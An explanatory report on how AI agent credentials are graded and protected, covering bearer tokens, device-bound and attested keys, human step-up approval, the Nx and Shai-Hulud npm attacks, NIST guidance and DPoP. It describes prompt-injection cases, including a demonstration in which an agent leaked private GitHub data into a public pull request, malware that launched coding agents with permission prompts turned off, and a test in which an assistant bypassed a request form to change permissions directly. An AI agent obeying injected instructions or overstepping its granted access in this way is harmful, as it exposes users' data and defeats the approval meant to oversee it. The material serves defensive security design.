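# Authorization strength of AI agent credentials: software tokens, device-bound keys, attestation and human approval

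## Software tokens, device-bound keys, attestation and approval

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks for a person by operating other software. A coding agent may read a repository, run tests, push changes and publish the result. Other agents pay for goods or file access requests inside a company. The services that handle these steps act only for parties they recognise, so the agent must present a credential, which is a secret or a proof computed from one. The service that receives the credential and decides whether to act on it is called the relying party.

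The authorization strength of a credential is how hard it is for anyone but the authorized agent to use it, and how well the relying party can check this. Some credentials work for anyone who has a copy. Others work only on one machine, and a few of these come with proof of this restriction.

"Authorization strength" is a descriptive phrase that no specification for agents appears to define. The nearest match is in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The August 2026 version sorts the keys used by the human who approves an action, not by the agent, into Class A (device-bound), Class B (software) and Class C (held by the company that runs the approval service). Schrock asks other protocols not to treat these classes as universal grades.

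Other documents number their grades, usually calling them assurance levels. Their scales differ, so a level means little unless its scale is named. NIST, the US standards agency, has long graded human logins but is still looking for baseline requirements for agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity program, told the Authenticate 2026 conference that standards are normally far more mature when the agency starts this kind of work, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

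### One package, four credentials

To publish a new version of a software package, a coding agent uploads the files to a registry, a public store from which other developers' tools download code, often automatically. Anyone who can publish under the package's name can put code on all of those developers' machines.

The weakest credential the agent might present is a bearer token, a secret string that works for whoever holds it, from any machine. The developer saves the string in a configuration file and the agent sends it with the upload. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a design for agent credentials that nobody has yet fully built, describes this as normal. Agents inherit whatever tokens are in the developer's environment, where the model, the programs it starts and any malware on the machine can read them. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by the security firm Astrix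 of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. It found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard protocol by which a user grants a program limited access to an account.

An attacker only needs to see the token once, and can find it in logs or the model's context window (the text the model has in view as it works) as well as in the file. A stolen token "is as good as the original", according to *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (2026), a working-group draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body. The thief can publish from anywhere until the token expires or somebody revokes it. The registry can check that the token is valid and which account it belongs to, but apart from hints such as a network address, it cannot tell whether the agent,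 the developer or a thief is using it.

The next grade uses public-key signing. The agent's software generates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the registry. A program with the private key can sign any message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing one requires the private key. The message includes something fresh, such as a random value the registry has just chosen, so an old signature cannot be reused. A key-bound token is one that the registry accepts only with a fresh signature from a named private key. DPoP, an extension of OAuth, produces such tokens. A private key that programs on the machine can read and copy is called a software key.

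A token bound to a private key is useless by itself if it leaks through a log. The attacker also needs the key, and getting it usually means running code on the developer's machine. The binding adds little protection against an attacker who can do that, because a malicious install script that can open the token file can usually open the key file too and steal both. The registry can verify that the sender of the package controlled the key at that moment, but not where the key is stored or how many copies exist.

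Secure hardware can prevent a private key from being copied. A Trusted Platform Module in a PC, or the Secure Enclave in an Apple device, is isolated from the main operating system. It generates a private key internally and signs data that other programs send it, but has no command that returns the key itself. A key held this way is called a device-bound key. An agent can use one to sign in directly or to obtain a short-lived key-bound token.

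An attacker cannot copy a device-bound key and has to use it in place, by getting code onto the machine, asking the hardware to sign, and publishing while the access lasts. Cleaning the machine ends the attack, whereas an attack with a copied software key continues until someone revokes the key. Ganesan acknowledges that a weakness remains because most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process asked for a signature. His design therefore relies on a background program that checks whether it launched the process making the request, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this software check.

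At this step, a signature from a chip and a signature from a key file pass the same test. The developer may say that the key is in hardware, but the registry cannot verify this from the signature.

Attestation provides a signed statement, traceable to a hardware or platform maker, about where a key is held or what software is running, so the registry doesn't have to take the developer's word for it. An attested key is a device-bound key whose storage the relying party has checked through attestation. An attacker already on the developer's machine can abuse an attested key as easily as an unattested one. But attestation lets the registry accept only hardware-held keys for publishing, which prevents someone who has broken into the developer's account from enrolling a key stored in a file.

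An attacker could still enrol a key in his own genuine device, because attestation evidence describes the device but doesn't show who has it. Ganesan's design handles this case separately by keeping every new agent credential unusable until a person has signed an approval for it.

*Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* (Hawkins, 2026), an IETF draft, applies the same check to payments. It requires the party that executes a payment to reject any key that can leave its hardware, since a signature from such a key is no evidence of where the signing took place. Hawkins discontinued the draft on 27 August 2026 (*Notice of Discontinuation*, 2026), so it is useful for its reasoning but not as a future standard. Hawkins also notes that the scheme, like all attestation, depends on the manufacturer's root key, so anyone who compromises that key compromises every authorization that relies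 on it.

### Copying, misuse and consent

All four grades concern whether somebody else can get hold of the credential. Device binding addresses this risk, and attestation gives the relying party evidence that the key is device-bound. Two other questions are easily confused with this one: whether the agent that rightfully holds the credential can be misled into using it, and whether a person agreed to the specific action.

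Agents are easy to mislead because reading untrusted text is part of their job. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads, such as a bug report or a README file, that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a bug report tells the agent to add a certain dependency and release at once. The agent complies, builds the package and requests a signature from the secure hardware. The key never leaves the hardware, and the signature and attestation are both genuine, but the registry publishes the attacker's code. Sweeney (2026) writes in another IETF draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, that a compromised prompt can direct an agent to misuse any credential it holds.

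Attesting the running software, rather than the key, mostly cannot detect prompt injection, because the affected agent is usually running exactly the program its maker released and only its input has changed. Hawkins warns that attestation shows that the running code is the code someone endorsed, not whether that code behaves well.

Security engineers called this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone steers into using its privileges for the wrong party. With agents, this can happen without hostile intent. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant whose only job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form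 and tried to change the permissions directly.

DIF recommends keeping the keys outside the agent, in a more predictable component that uses them on its behalf. This stops an attacker from using a prompt to extract a copy of the key, but the attacker can still get the agent to request a signature. A better defence against misuse is to limit what a signature can achieve. A mandate, which is a statement signed by a person, does this by setting what an agent may do, within what limits and until when. If the mandate names one package on one registry, a misled agent can damage that package but not the developer's other projects. Ganesan concedes that an attacker who controls what the agent reads can misuse any service the mandate permits, and that the mandate only limits the damage.

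No property of the agent's key can provide human consent, which is a separate issue from theft or misuse. Schrock distinguishes consent from platform attestation by the source of trust. Attestation goes back to a hardware maker, who can vouch for a chip but does not know whether a named human authorized an action. Bu (2026), in *Agent Principal Binding*, also an IETF draft, likewise treats who authorized a task, which agent is acting and what authority it received as separate claims. A mandate does carry consent, but it is given in advance to a whole class of actions, so a developer who signed one in March did not agree to the particular release that goes out in June.

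### Asking a person

For that, the registry needs a step-up approval, which is a person's fresh decision on one action, required before the agent may carry it out. The person usually approves with a passkey, a key pair for one website that they use through a device. Some passkeys sync between a person's devices, while others stay bound to one. The browser, not the user, determines which site a signature is for, so a fake page can't obtain a signature that works on the real site. Every use also requires a human gesture, so passkeys suit the person supervising an autonomous program but work poorly as credentials for the program itself.

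When someone logs in, the passkey signs a random challenge. Ganesan and Schrock both put something else in the challenge's place: a hash of the action. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, computed so that any change to the data gives a different result. For the package, an approval would run roughly like this:

1. The agent asks to publish, and the approver's phone shows the package name, the version and the fingerprint of the files.
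2. The approver touches the sensor, and the phone signs the hash of that description.
3. The registry computes the same hash from the upload it has received, and publishes only if the two agree.

If the agent swaps the files after the approver has touched the sensor, the hashes differ and the registry rejects them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) states this condition formally: whenever an effect Δ′ executes under an approval *ap*, its hash *h*(Δ′) must equal *ap.h*, the hash the person signed. The effect never includes the agent's justification for the action. Each approval also carries an expiry time and a single-use number, and permits at most one execution.

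The same paper requires that nothing within reach of the agent, its tools or the machine it runs on be able to read, forge, answer, overlay or replay the approval. A confirmation code sent to an inbox the agent can read fails this condition, even though a security department would count it as a second factor for a human. An "approve" button in a browser that the agent controls also fails.

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, distinguishes user presence (someone interacted with the device, typically by touch) from user verification (the device also checked a PIN, password or biometric). Gervais argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that neither amounts to approval of a specific action, and that the approval screen must take its critical details from the same structured description that the service will enforce. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposal, requires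 the approver to have independent authority over the transaction. The approval covers only that transaction and leaves the agent's standing permissions unchanged.

*Approve What, Exactly?* acknowledges that even with all of these measures in place, a person can approve something harmful that the screen describes truthfully. In the package example, the name and version look right, and the approver can't judge the code from the fingerprint of the files, which is a string of characters. She has in effect agreed only that a release should go out now. Requiring her approval is enough to stop a release nobody expected, but it is a weak defence against bad code inside an expected one unless she has reviewed the code some other way.

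### Does strength replace approval?

Every approval takes a person's attention, so letting a strong enough credential replace it is attractive. Ganesan's design does this only for routine calls, which proceed on the mandate alone. He expects frequent prompts to cause approval fatigue, and says user studies are needed to find out whether people read them carefully. Galluzzo has a similar worry about "consent exhaustion". Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, would let some low-risk tasks proceed without a new human decision and keep the control proportionate to the harm a mistake would cause.

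For consequential actions, the proposals tend to ask for both a strong credential and human approval. Ganesan's sample policy for the package registry reads "publishing requires AL2 and human approval", where AL2 is the grade on his scale for keys in dedicated secure hardware. Hawkins argued that payments need both because consent establishes that someone wanted the money spent, while attestation establishes which program may spend it. If the registry requires approval for releases but accepts a bearer token for everything else, a thief with the token can still do whatever needs no approval.

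That argument rests on definitions and leaves the practical question open. A registry, bank or employer has to decide whether a device-bound or attested key with a narrow mandate is ever enough to let an agent act alone, and which actions require a person's approval as well as the key. The answer depends largely on whether attackers copy agents' credentials or persuade the agents to use them.

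## Stolen developer and agent tokens, 2025 and 2026

In the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks of 2025, malicious software packages copied developers' secrets, which the attackers could then use from their own computers. In a demonstration by security researchers the same year, an AI agent followed an attacker's instructions and used its own valid access to GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, without anyone copying its credentials.

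### The Nx packages

Nx is a tool for building software projects, with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers used the project's own publishing token to publish malicious versions of Nx on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. This was a bearer token, which the project kept as a secret that its automated release pipeline could read. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the attack for the Nx team, reports that an outsider ran commands inside one of the project's automated checks on GitHub. Those commands started the release pipeline with an altered script that sent the token out.

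Because the token worked from anywhere, the attackers could skip the pipeline and upload their packages directly. The packages lacked provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built them, and the Nx team recognised the attack by its absence. But users can still install a package that lacks provenance.

On each machine that installed one, a script searched for more credentials, including GitHub and npm tokens, API keys and the private keys that developers use to log in to servers. It then used the victim's own GitHub command-line program to upload them to a public repository (a project's collection of files). GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of which still worked. The figure 1,079 is described in the article's summary as the number of developer systems the secrets came from, but in its analysis as the number of public repositories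 containing at least one secret, so the number of machines may be different.

The script also asked any AI coding tools it found to search the victim's files and list what they found. GitGuardian reports that it tried this on 366 systems and got a list from only 95, apparently because many of the tools refused. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports hundreds of successes and adds that the script launched the tools with settings that turn off their permission prompts. An approval step gives little protection if any program on the machine can start the agent without it.

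The malicious packages stayed available for four hours before npm removed them and revoked all of the project's tokens. This stopped the publishing, but the attackers still had the victims' own tokens. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, they started using the stolen GitHub tokens about 44 hours after npm's revocation to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories and found 82,901 further secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. GitHub took down most of the repositories from the first phase, but the tokens published in them kept working until somebody revoked them.

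### The Shai-Hulud worm

About three weeks later, the Shai-Hulud attack automated the step from one victim to the next with a worm, a program that spreads by itself. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) dates the first notice of the worm to 14 September 2025 and says it entered npm through compromised maintainer accounts.

*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a worm that compromised more than 500 npm packages. On infected machines, the worm looked for personal access tokens, which are strings that let a program act on a user's GitHub account, and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It sent what it found to the attacker and posted it in a public repository. It then logged in to npm as the victim, added its code to other packages and published them.

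GitHub, which runs npm, stopped this wave by removing those packages and blocking uploads that contained known traces of the malware. Neither measure affected the stolen credentials, so CISA told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately. The block also failed to keep out a modified version of the worm. On 25 November, NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) warned that this version was in almost 500 packages.

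GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes data that the second wave of malware took from 6,943 machines, and finds 33,185 unique secrets. At least 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian checked them. Each working secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs and code editor settings, so removing it from one file would usually have left several copies. The sample contains only machines that installed an infected package, and 59% of them were build servers rather than personal computers, so it can't give the average for all developers. GitGuardian suspects that the true numbers are higher because the malware did not search places such as agents' memory folders.

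### How common static secrets are in agent tooling

Neither attack needed an AI agent, but agents often run on these same machines and use the same kinds of secret. The Astrix survey that Ganesan cites, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), estimates that about 88% of servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) need credentials. It found static keys or access tokens in 53% of servers and OAuth in 8.5%.

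These percentages come from documentation, which doesn't show how the people who install a server store their keys. Astrix downloaded the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages are presumably based on about 3,600 servers. Skverer doubts the 88% figure because the model was probably unreliable at judging whether a server needed credentials. For another 26.4% of servers, the README mentioned credentials but the model could not tell which type. Among those it could classify, static secrets outnumbered OAuth by about six to one. The sample also favours popular repositories.

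MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, but many of the services behind MCP servers don't offer it, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). A server for such a service has to ask its user for an API key.

OAuth by itself does not prevent copying either, because an ordinary OAuth token is still a bearer token. GitGuardian found 386 OAuth tokens and 581 personal access tokens among the working credentials from the second Shai-Hulud wave. The 8.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of servers that are safe from token theft.

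GitGuardian's 2026 report has a newer count, based on leaked secrets instead of documentation. The company, which sells tools for detecting such leaks, scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. In 2025 it found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. The second figure is a minimum because GitGuardian cannot test keys for many services. Both figures exclude secrets in private repositories or on laptops. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, many of which tell users to put the key directly in the configuration file.

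Agents can also leak secrets through the code they help write. In 2025, 3.2% of commits that listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author exposed a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian reports that the rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the rate for human authors. The yearly average is slightly above the August peak, so the two figures probably use different measures. Because the rate fell after August, the yearly average is a poor guide to more recent behaviour.

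### When the attacker's code is still running

Device binding, which a later section covers, would have made the copied GitHub tokens useless on the attackers' computers. The second phase of the Nx attack relied on such copies, since it began almost two days after npm had removed the packages. Binding would also help with leaked credentials that nobody revokes. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

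Device binding helps much less while malicious code is on the machine. The Nx script could upload its findings by running the victim's GitHub program, so it didn't need to copy a token. If that program had used a device-bound key, the hardware would probably have signed the script's requests too. The script could then have exposed the private repositories immediately instead of two days later. Binding would still have forced the attackers to finish before the victim removed the malware.

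Binding a key to a device hardly restricts a worm, because the worm acts automatically. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes malware that searches the local system for tokens it can use to keep spreading. If it found a device-bound key instead, it could use the hardware to sign one upload, publish an infected package and continue spreading from the next victim's machine. Only a key that requires a person's touch for every signature would hinder it, but a build server runs with nobody present to touch the key.

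The theft of Nx's own publishing token shows the same limit. The attackers' script was running inside Nx's release pipeline, so it could have tried to publish from there even if the token had been bound to that pipeline. The malicious packages might then have carried valid provenance, and the Nx team would have lost the clue that exposed the attack.

Nx has since adopted trusted publishing, so npm authenticates the project's pipeline without a long-lived token that could be stolen. Nx also requires a person to approve every release with a second factor, which an attacker can't supply from inside the pipeline.

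In May 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced staged publishing, which offers other npm projects a similar protection. It holds a new version until someone approves it with a second factor, even if the upload used a valid credential. This would stop the worm at the publishing step, but only for packages whose maintainers have turned the feature on. GitHub also announced that version 12 of the npm client would disable install scripts by default. Both attacks used these scripts to run their code.

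### A valid token and a malicious bug report

The third incident was a demonstration that involved no malware or stolen credential. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack in May 2025 on repositories the researchers had set up for it. The target was an agent connected to the GitHub MCP server, GitHub's official program for letting agents read and change repositories. The agent had access to a user's private repositories and to the same user's public repository, where anyone can file a bug report.

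The researchers filed a report containing a prompt injection. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open reports. The agent read the malicious one, collected information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read if the repository is public. The leaked details included the fictional user's salary and plans to move to South America.

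Invariant Labs does not specify the type of credential or where it was stored. It may well have been a personal access token in a text file. GitHub required such a token for the version of the server that runs on the user's computer, and a GitHub setup guide told users of Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, to paste the token into a configuration file. Better storage would not have changed the outcome, because GitHub received valid requests from a program that the user had authorised.

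There was also no stolen token to revoke and no faulty code to repair. Invariant Labs calls the problem architectural and says that GitHub cannot solve it through server changes alone. It mainly suggests narrowing the agent's access, for example with a rule that allows only one repository per session. Under that rule, the agent could have read the malicious report but not the private data. Invariant Labs sells a product that enforces such rules, but the same reasoning supports giving the agent a token for the public repository only. Both restrictions also prevent the agent from doing legitimate work across several projects.

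GitHub has since added partial defences. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began blocking agents' requests to public repositories if the requests contained an exposed secret, such as an access token. This does not catch other private data, such as a salary. In December GitHub (2025) introduced filters that remove hidden text from bug reports by default, but instructions in visible text still reach the agent. The same release added an optional "Lockdown mode", which hides public-repository content from the agent if its writer lacks permission to change the code. This would have stopped the demonstration if the attacker lacked that permission, but it also prevents the agent from reading genuine bug reports by outsiders, who write many of the useful ones.

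Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also warns of approval fatigue. In the demonstration, only the pull request made anything public. If the application had let the agent read freely and asked for approval only before publishing, showing the full text, the user would have had one prompt to check and a good chance of noticing the salary in the text.

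## NIST's levels for human logins

The Nx and Shai-Hulud attackers relied on copyable credentials. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) specifies when US government services must refuse such credentials from people logging in, using a scale of three authentication assurance levels (AALs). The rule is in SP 800-63B-4, the volume on logins in the current edition of the guidelines, SP 800-63-4. This volume covers federal systems, and other organisations may adopt it.

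An AAL applies to a login, not a device. The same security key can support an AAL1 or AAL3 login, depending on what the person uses with it.

### What each level requires

NIST uses the term "authenticator" for anything a person logs in with, such as a password or a phone app that generates codes. Each authenticator supplies one or more factors: something the person knows, something they have or something they are.

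AAL1 requires only one factor, such as a password. AAL2 requires two different factors. The person can combine a password with a code from her phone, or use a single authenticator that needs both factors, such as a phone that signs only after recognising her fingerprint. NIST accepts a biometric such as a fingerprint only together with a physical authenticator.

AAL3 also requires two factors, and it is the first level where one of them must be a device-bound key. The login must also resist phishing, meaning that a fake site can't obtain anything that works on the real one. At AAL2 a service only has to offer a phishing-resistant option, although federal agencies must require their own staff, contractors and partners to use one.

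| Requirement | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One | Two | Two, including a private key |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Service must offer it | Required |
| Replay resistance (a recorded login is useless later) | Not required | Required | Required |
| Authentication intent (the person responds to each request) | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Key that can leave its hardware | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
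| Time before a new login | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

AAL3 authenticators need validation under FIPS 140, the government's testing scheme for cryptographic products, but only at Level 1, the lowest of four. Protection against copying comes from a separate requirement that hardware isolate the key from the rest of the machine. NIST also recommends, but does not require, that AAL3 hardware resist side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a key from the time or power a chip uses.

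The 12-hour limit at AAL3 is the only mandatory time limit in the table. After an idle timeout, AAL2 lets a person return with just a password or a fingerprint, while AAL3 requires the full login again. These limits matter because the service checks the security key only at login, then gives the browser a session secret and recognises the person by that. An ordinary session secret is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it doesn't need the security key.

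### One person, three logins

Suppose a woman can log in to a federal benefits site with a password plus a code, a synced passkey, or a hardware security key.

A password and a code from an app on the user's phone together reach AAL2, because the user knows the password and has the phone. They can't reach AAL3 because the user could type both into a fake site, which could pass them to the real site before the code expires. The real site also has to store a copy of the secret the app uses to compute codes, so a break-in there could expose it. AAL3 avoids this by requiring public-key cryptography, where the site holds only the public key. A password and a code sent by email would not reach AAL2, because NIST does not accept email for such codes.

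The synced passkey also reaches AAL2 if her phone requires a fingerprint or PIN before it signs. It resists phishing, so it is a better login than the password and code, which are also rated AAL2. NIST bars it from AAL3 because syncing exports the private key.

The hardware security key reaches AAL3 if it has the required validation and she either unlocks it with a PIN or also enters a password on the site. If the site asks only for a touch of the key, the login has one factor and stays at AAL1, even though no one can copy the key. A passkey held in the secure hardware of her laptop could also qualify for AAL3, as long as it never syncs.

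### Synced and device-bound passkeys

When a passkey syncs, the device encrypts the private key and uploads a copy to the user's account with a company such as Apple or Google. The user's other devices then download the copy from that account. NIST permits this at AAL2 on several conditions, including that any exported copy is encrypted and that access to the copy in the cloud requires a two-factor login.

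An attacker who takes over the cloud account may therefore obtain the passkey without needing her phone. Some systems also let the owner share a passkey, and a fraudster could persuade her to do so. A device-bound passkey prevents both attacks, but if she loses the device, she loses the passkey too. She then needs a spare or has to go through account recovery, which gives attackers another way in. For most people, the choice between the two kinds of passkey probably matters less than switching from passwords to either one, because both stop phishing.

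The service cannot always tell which kind it has received. Under the WebAuthn standard, the data a passkey signs includes a marker showing whether the key can be backed up. A device that follows the standard sets the marker correctly, but a program imitating a device can set it to anything. Attestation would let the service check, yet none of the three AALs requires it. NIST treats attestation as information about an authenticator, usually sent at registration, that a service may use to judge risk. An agency can also meet the hardware requirement by handing out security keys of a tested model and registering them itself.

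### Two shorter vocabularies

Many services leave the login to an identity provider, such as Google or an employer's login system. The provider checks the user's identity and sends the service a signed token that identifies her. The internet standard *Authentication Method Reference Values* (RFC 8176; Jones, Hunt and Nadalin, 2017) defines short codes that the provider can use to list her login methods. The code `swk` means that she proved possession of a software-secured key, and `hwk` means that the key was hardware-secured.

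For the woman's security key, the list might be `hwk`, `pin` and `mfa` (multi-factor authentication). For her password and code, it would be `pwd`, `otp` and `mfa`. Her synced passkey is harder to classify because the standard predates synced passkeys and distinguishes keys by how they are secured, not by whether they can be exported. A phone may protect the passkey in hardware while a copy sits in the cloud, so a provider could justify either `hwk` or `swk`, the code for a software-secured key.

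The identity provider asserts these values. The service can verify the provider's signature, so it knows who made the claim, but it cannot check the key itself. If the value is `hwk`, the service cannot tell whether the provider verified an attestation or assumed that the key was in hardware. Jones and colleagues also warn services against depending on particular codes, because the methods that count as adequate change over time.

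The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID for Verifiable Credential Issuance* (2025) gives the relying party more to check. It is a specification for digital wallets, the phone apps that hold documents such as a driving licence. Before issuing a licence, an authority may want to know how well the wallet protects the private key to which the licence will be tied. The wallet can send a key attestation, a signed statement that lists one or more public keys and describes how the matching private keys are protected.

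The `key_storage` field records how much effort an attacker would need to defeat the storage. Its four standard values are basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high, taken from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for laboratories that test security products. The laboratories consider the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would take. A separate field, `user_authentication`, uses the same values for the PIN or fingerprint check that unlocks the key. The attestation therefore has separate ratings for key storage and user authentication, which an AAL combines in one number.

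The wallet provider or the maker of the key storage signs the attestation. The issuing authority can verify the signature, decide whether it trusts the signer, and refuse keys rated below a chosen value. It can't test the chip, so it relies on the signer for the rating. A shop that later asks to see the licence normally doesn't receive the key attestation and has to trust that the authority checked it.

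### Where the levels fail for agents

SP 800-63B-4 covers remote logins by users and has no level for a program acting alone. Some of its requirements would still suit one, since a key that cannot leave its hardware and a signature that cannot be replayed protect an agent's credential just as they protect a person's. But AAL2 and AAL3 also require things only a person can supply.

Suppose the coding agent from the package example signs with a key in a Trusted Platform Module. Nobody can copy the key, but the agent uses it without a PIN or fingerprint, so it provides only one factor. If the registry applied NIST's scale literally, this login would reach AAL1, the same level as a password. The developer could add a second factor by saving a password for the agent in a configuration file, but malware that can sign with the key can usually read that file too, so the password would add almost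 no protection.

The OpenID fields fit this agent better. An attestation could rate the agent's key storage as high and omit the user authentication field, because both fields are optional. That would show the registry that the key is hard to extract without implying that a person unlocked it. But the specification was designed for wallets that people use, so a registry would have to decide for itself what to accept from an agent.

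The requirement for authentication intent is harder to adapt to agents. It makes a person respond to every authentication request so that malware can't easily use her key without her knowledge. An agent's key has to sign with nobody present, so it can't meet this requirement.

The time limits have a similar problem. A 15-minute idle limit protects a person who walks away from her desk. An agent's overnight job could pass the 12-hour limit with nobody there to log in. The agent could log itself in again, which would let the service refuse a revoked key but would not show that anyone still wanted the job done. The optional fraud checks also suit people better than agents. Temoshok and colleagues list a login from a cloud service's network address as one possible warning sign, but many agents run in the cloud.

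People can also avoid all of these difficulties by lending their own logins to agents, which has become common according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. Temoshok and colleagues write that the AALs protect against credential theft but not against people who willingly share their credentials, and that few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing.

For example, a developer might log in with her security key and then let an agent work in her browser. The service records a genuine AAL3 login, and for up to 12 hours it may attribute everything the agent does to her. The level is still correct for the login, but it does not show who is acting now. NIST recognises part of this problem for OAuth access tokens, which can remain valid after the user has left. It tells services not to treat such a token alone as evidence that the user is present.

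### What NIST has said about agents in 2026

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstrations from commercial products, opened a project on agents in February with the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It proposed a demonstration in enterprise settings, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. NIST (2026) asked the public which standards organisations use for agents, how to identify and authorise them, how to keep records that nobody can later disown, and how to limit prompt injection. NIST also asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, according to WorkOS, which sells login software; the AALs already answer that question for people.

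Galluzzo told the Authenticate conference that about 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. He said opinion was divided over whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, with more support for extensions. The centre decided to cover consumers' agents as well as those inside companies. It has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

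The August blog post draws on the same comments and is the most specific about credentials. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. It criticises static API keys and long-lived bearer tokens, and recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. It also names DPoP, the OAuth extension for key-bound tokens, as a way to prevent many kinds of token theft. This recommendation doesn't require hardware, unlike AAL3, because DPoP also works with software keys. The post mentions hardware mainly as an advantage that many people expect from running agents in the cloud.

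NIST considers existing standards a good start for companies. OAuth can delegate access, and SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs their own identities, can identify the agent. Consumers' agents are harder because the service does not control how they are set up and may not be able to tell them from their users. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on authenticators for agents that could be tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

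The post also covers the developer who runs an agent under her own account on her own computer. The agent can then impersonate her and use all of her access, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, and is wary of relying on constant human approval instead because of approval fatigue.

In September the centre outlined a demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. The package example also involves software development, so the results could be directly relevant to what a registry should require.

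Booth's second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October and set out ten design principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent has an identity separate from the people and systems it works for, and others can trace it to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people are involved when the stakes are higher. The agent must not be able to alter the log of its actions. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which addresses confused deputy attacks more directly than any AAL does. To stop these attacks, NIST combines limited delegation and least privilege with access decisions that do not depend on the agent's judgement.

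Organisations should apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, the environment it runs in, and the data and tools it can use. The tenets are guidance for designing a system and provide no scale for grading credentials, so a registry that wants hardware-held keys from agents still has to write its own rule. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The centre plans to use the tenets in demonstrations for companies and consumers, then publish a practice guide with example systems that others can build.

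## Tokens bound to a key: DPoP and Chrome's device-bound sessions

In an August blog post, NIST recommends DPoP, which binds tokens to a key, as a defense against the theft of agents' credentials. Google has built a related protection for session cookies, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), into Chrome. These cookies hold the secret that a site gives the browser after login. DPoP requires a signature on every request, though the key can be in software. With DBSC, Chrome on Windows keeps the key in hardware and signs only when the cookie needs renewing.

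### How DPoP works

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define the mechanism, which is the IETF standard RFC 9449. In OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens and the relying party accepts them. For the coding agent from the package example, the process would be:

1. The agent's software generates a key pair.
2. It asks the authorization server for a token and attaches a proof, a short signed message that includes the public key.
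3. The authorization server checks the signature and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
4. For every request to the registry, the software signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The registry compares the proof with the token and the request, and refuses the request if anything differs.

The standard's example token, shortened, contains:

```
{
  "sub": "someone@example.com",
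  "exp": 1562266216,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." }
}
```

The `jkt` value is the fingerprint of the public key, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The authorization server signs the token, so a thief can't swap in the fingerprint of their own key. Some authorization servers issue random strings instead, and the service then gets the fingerprint from the authorization server.

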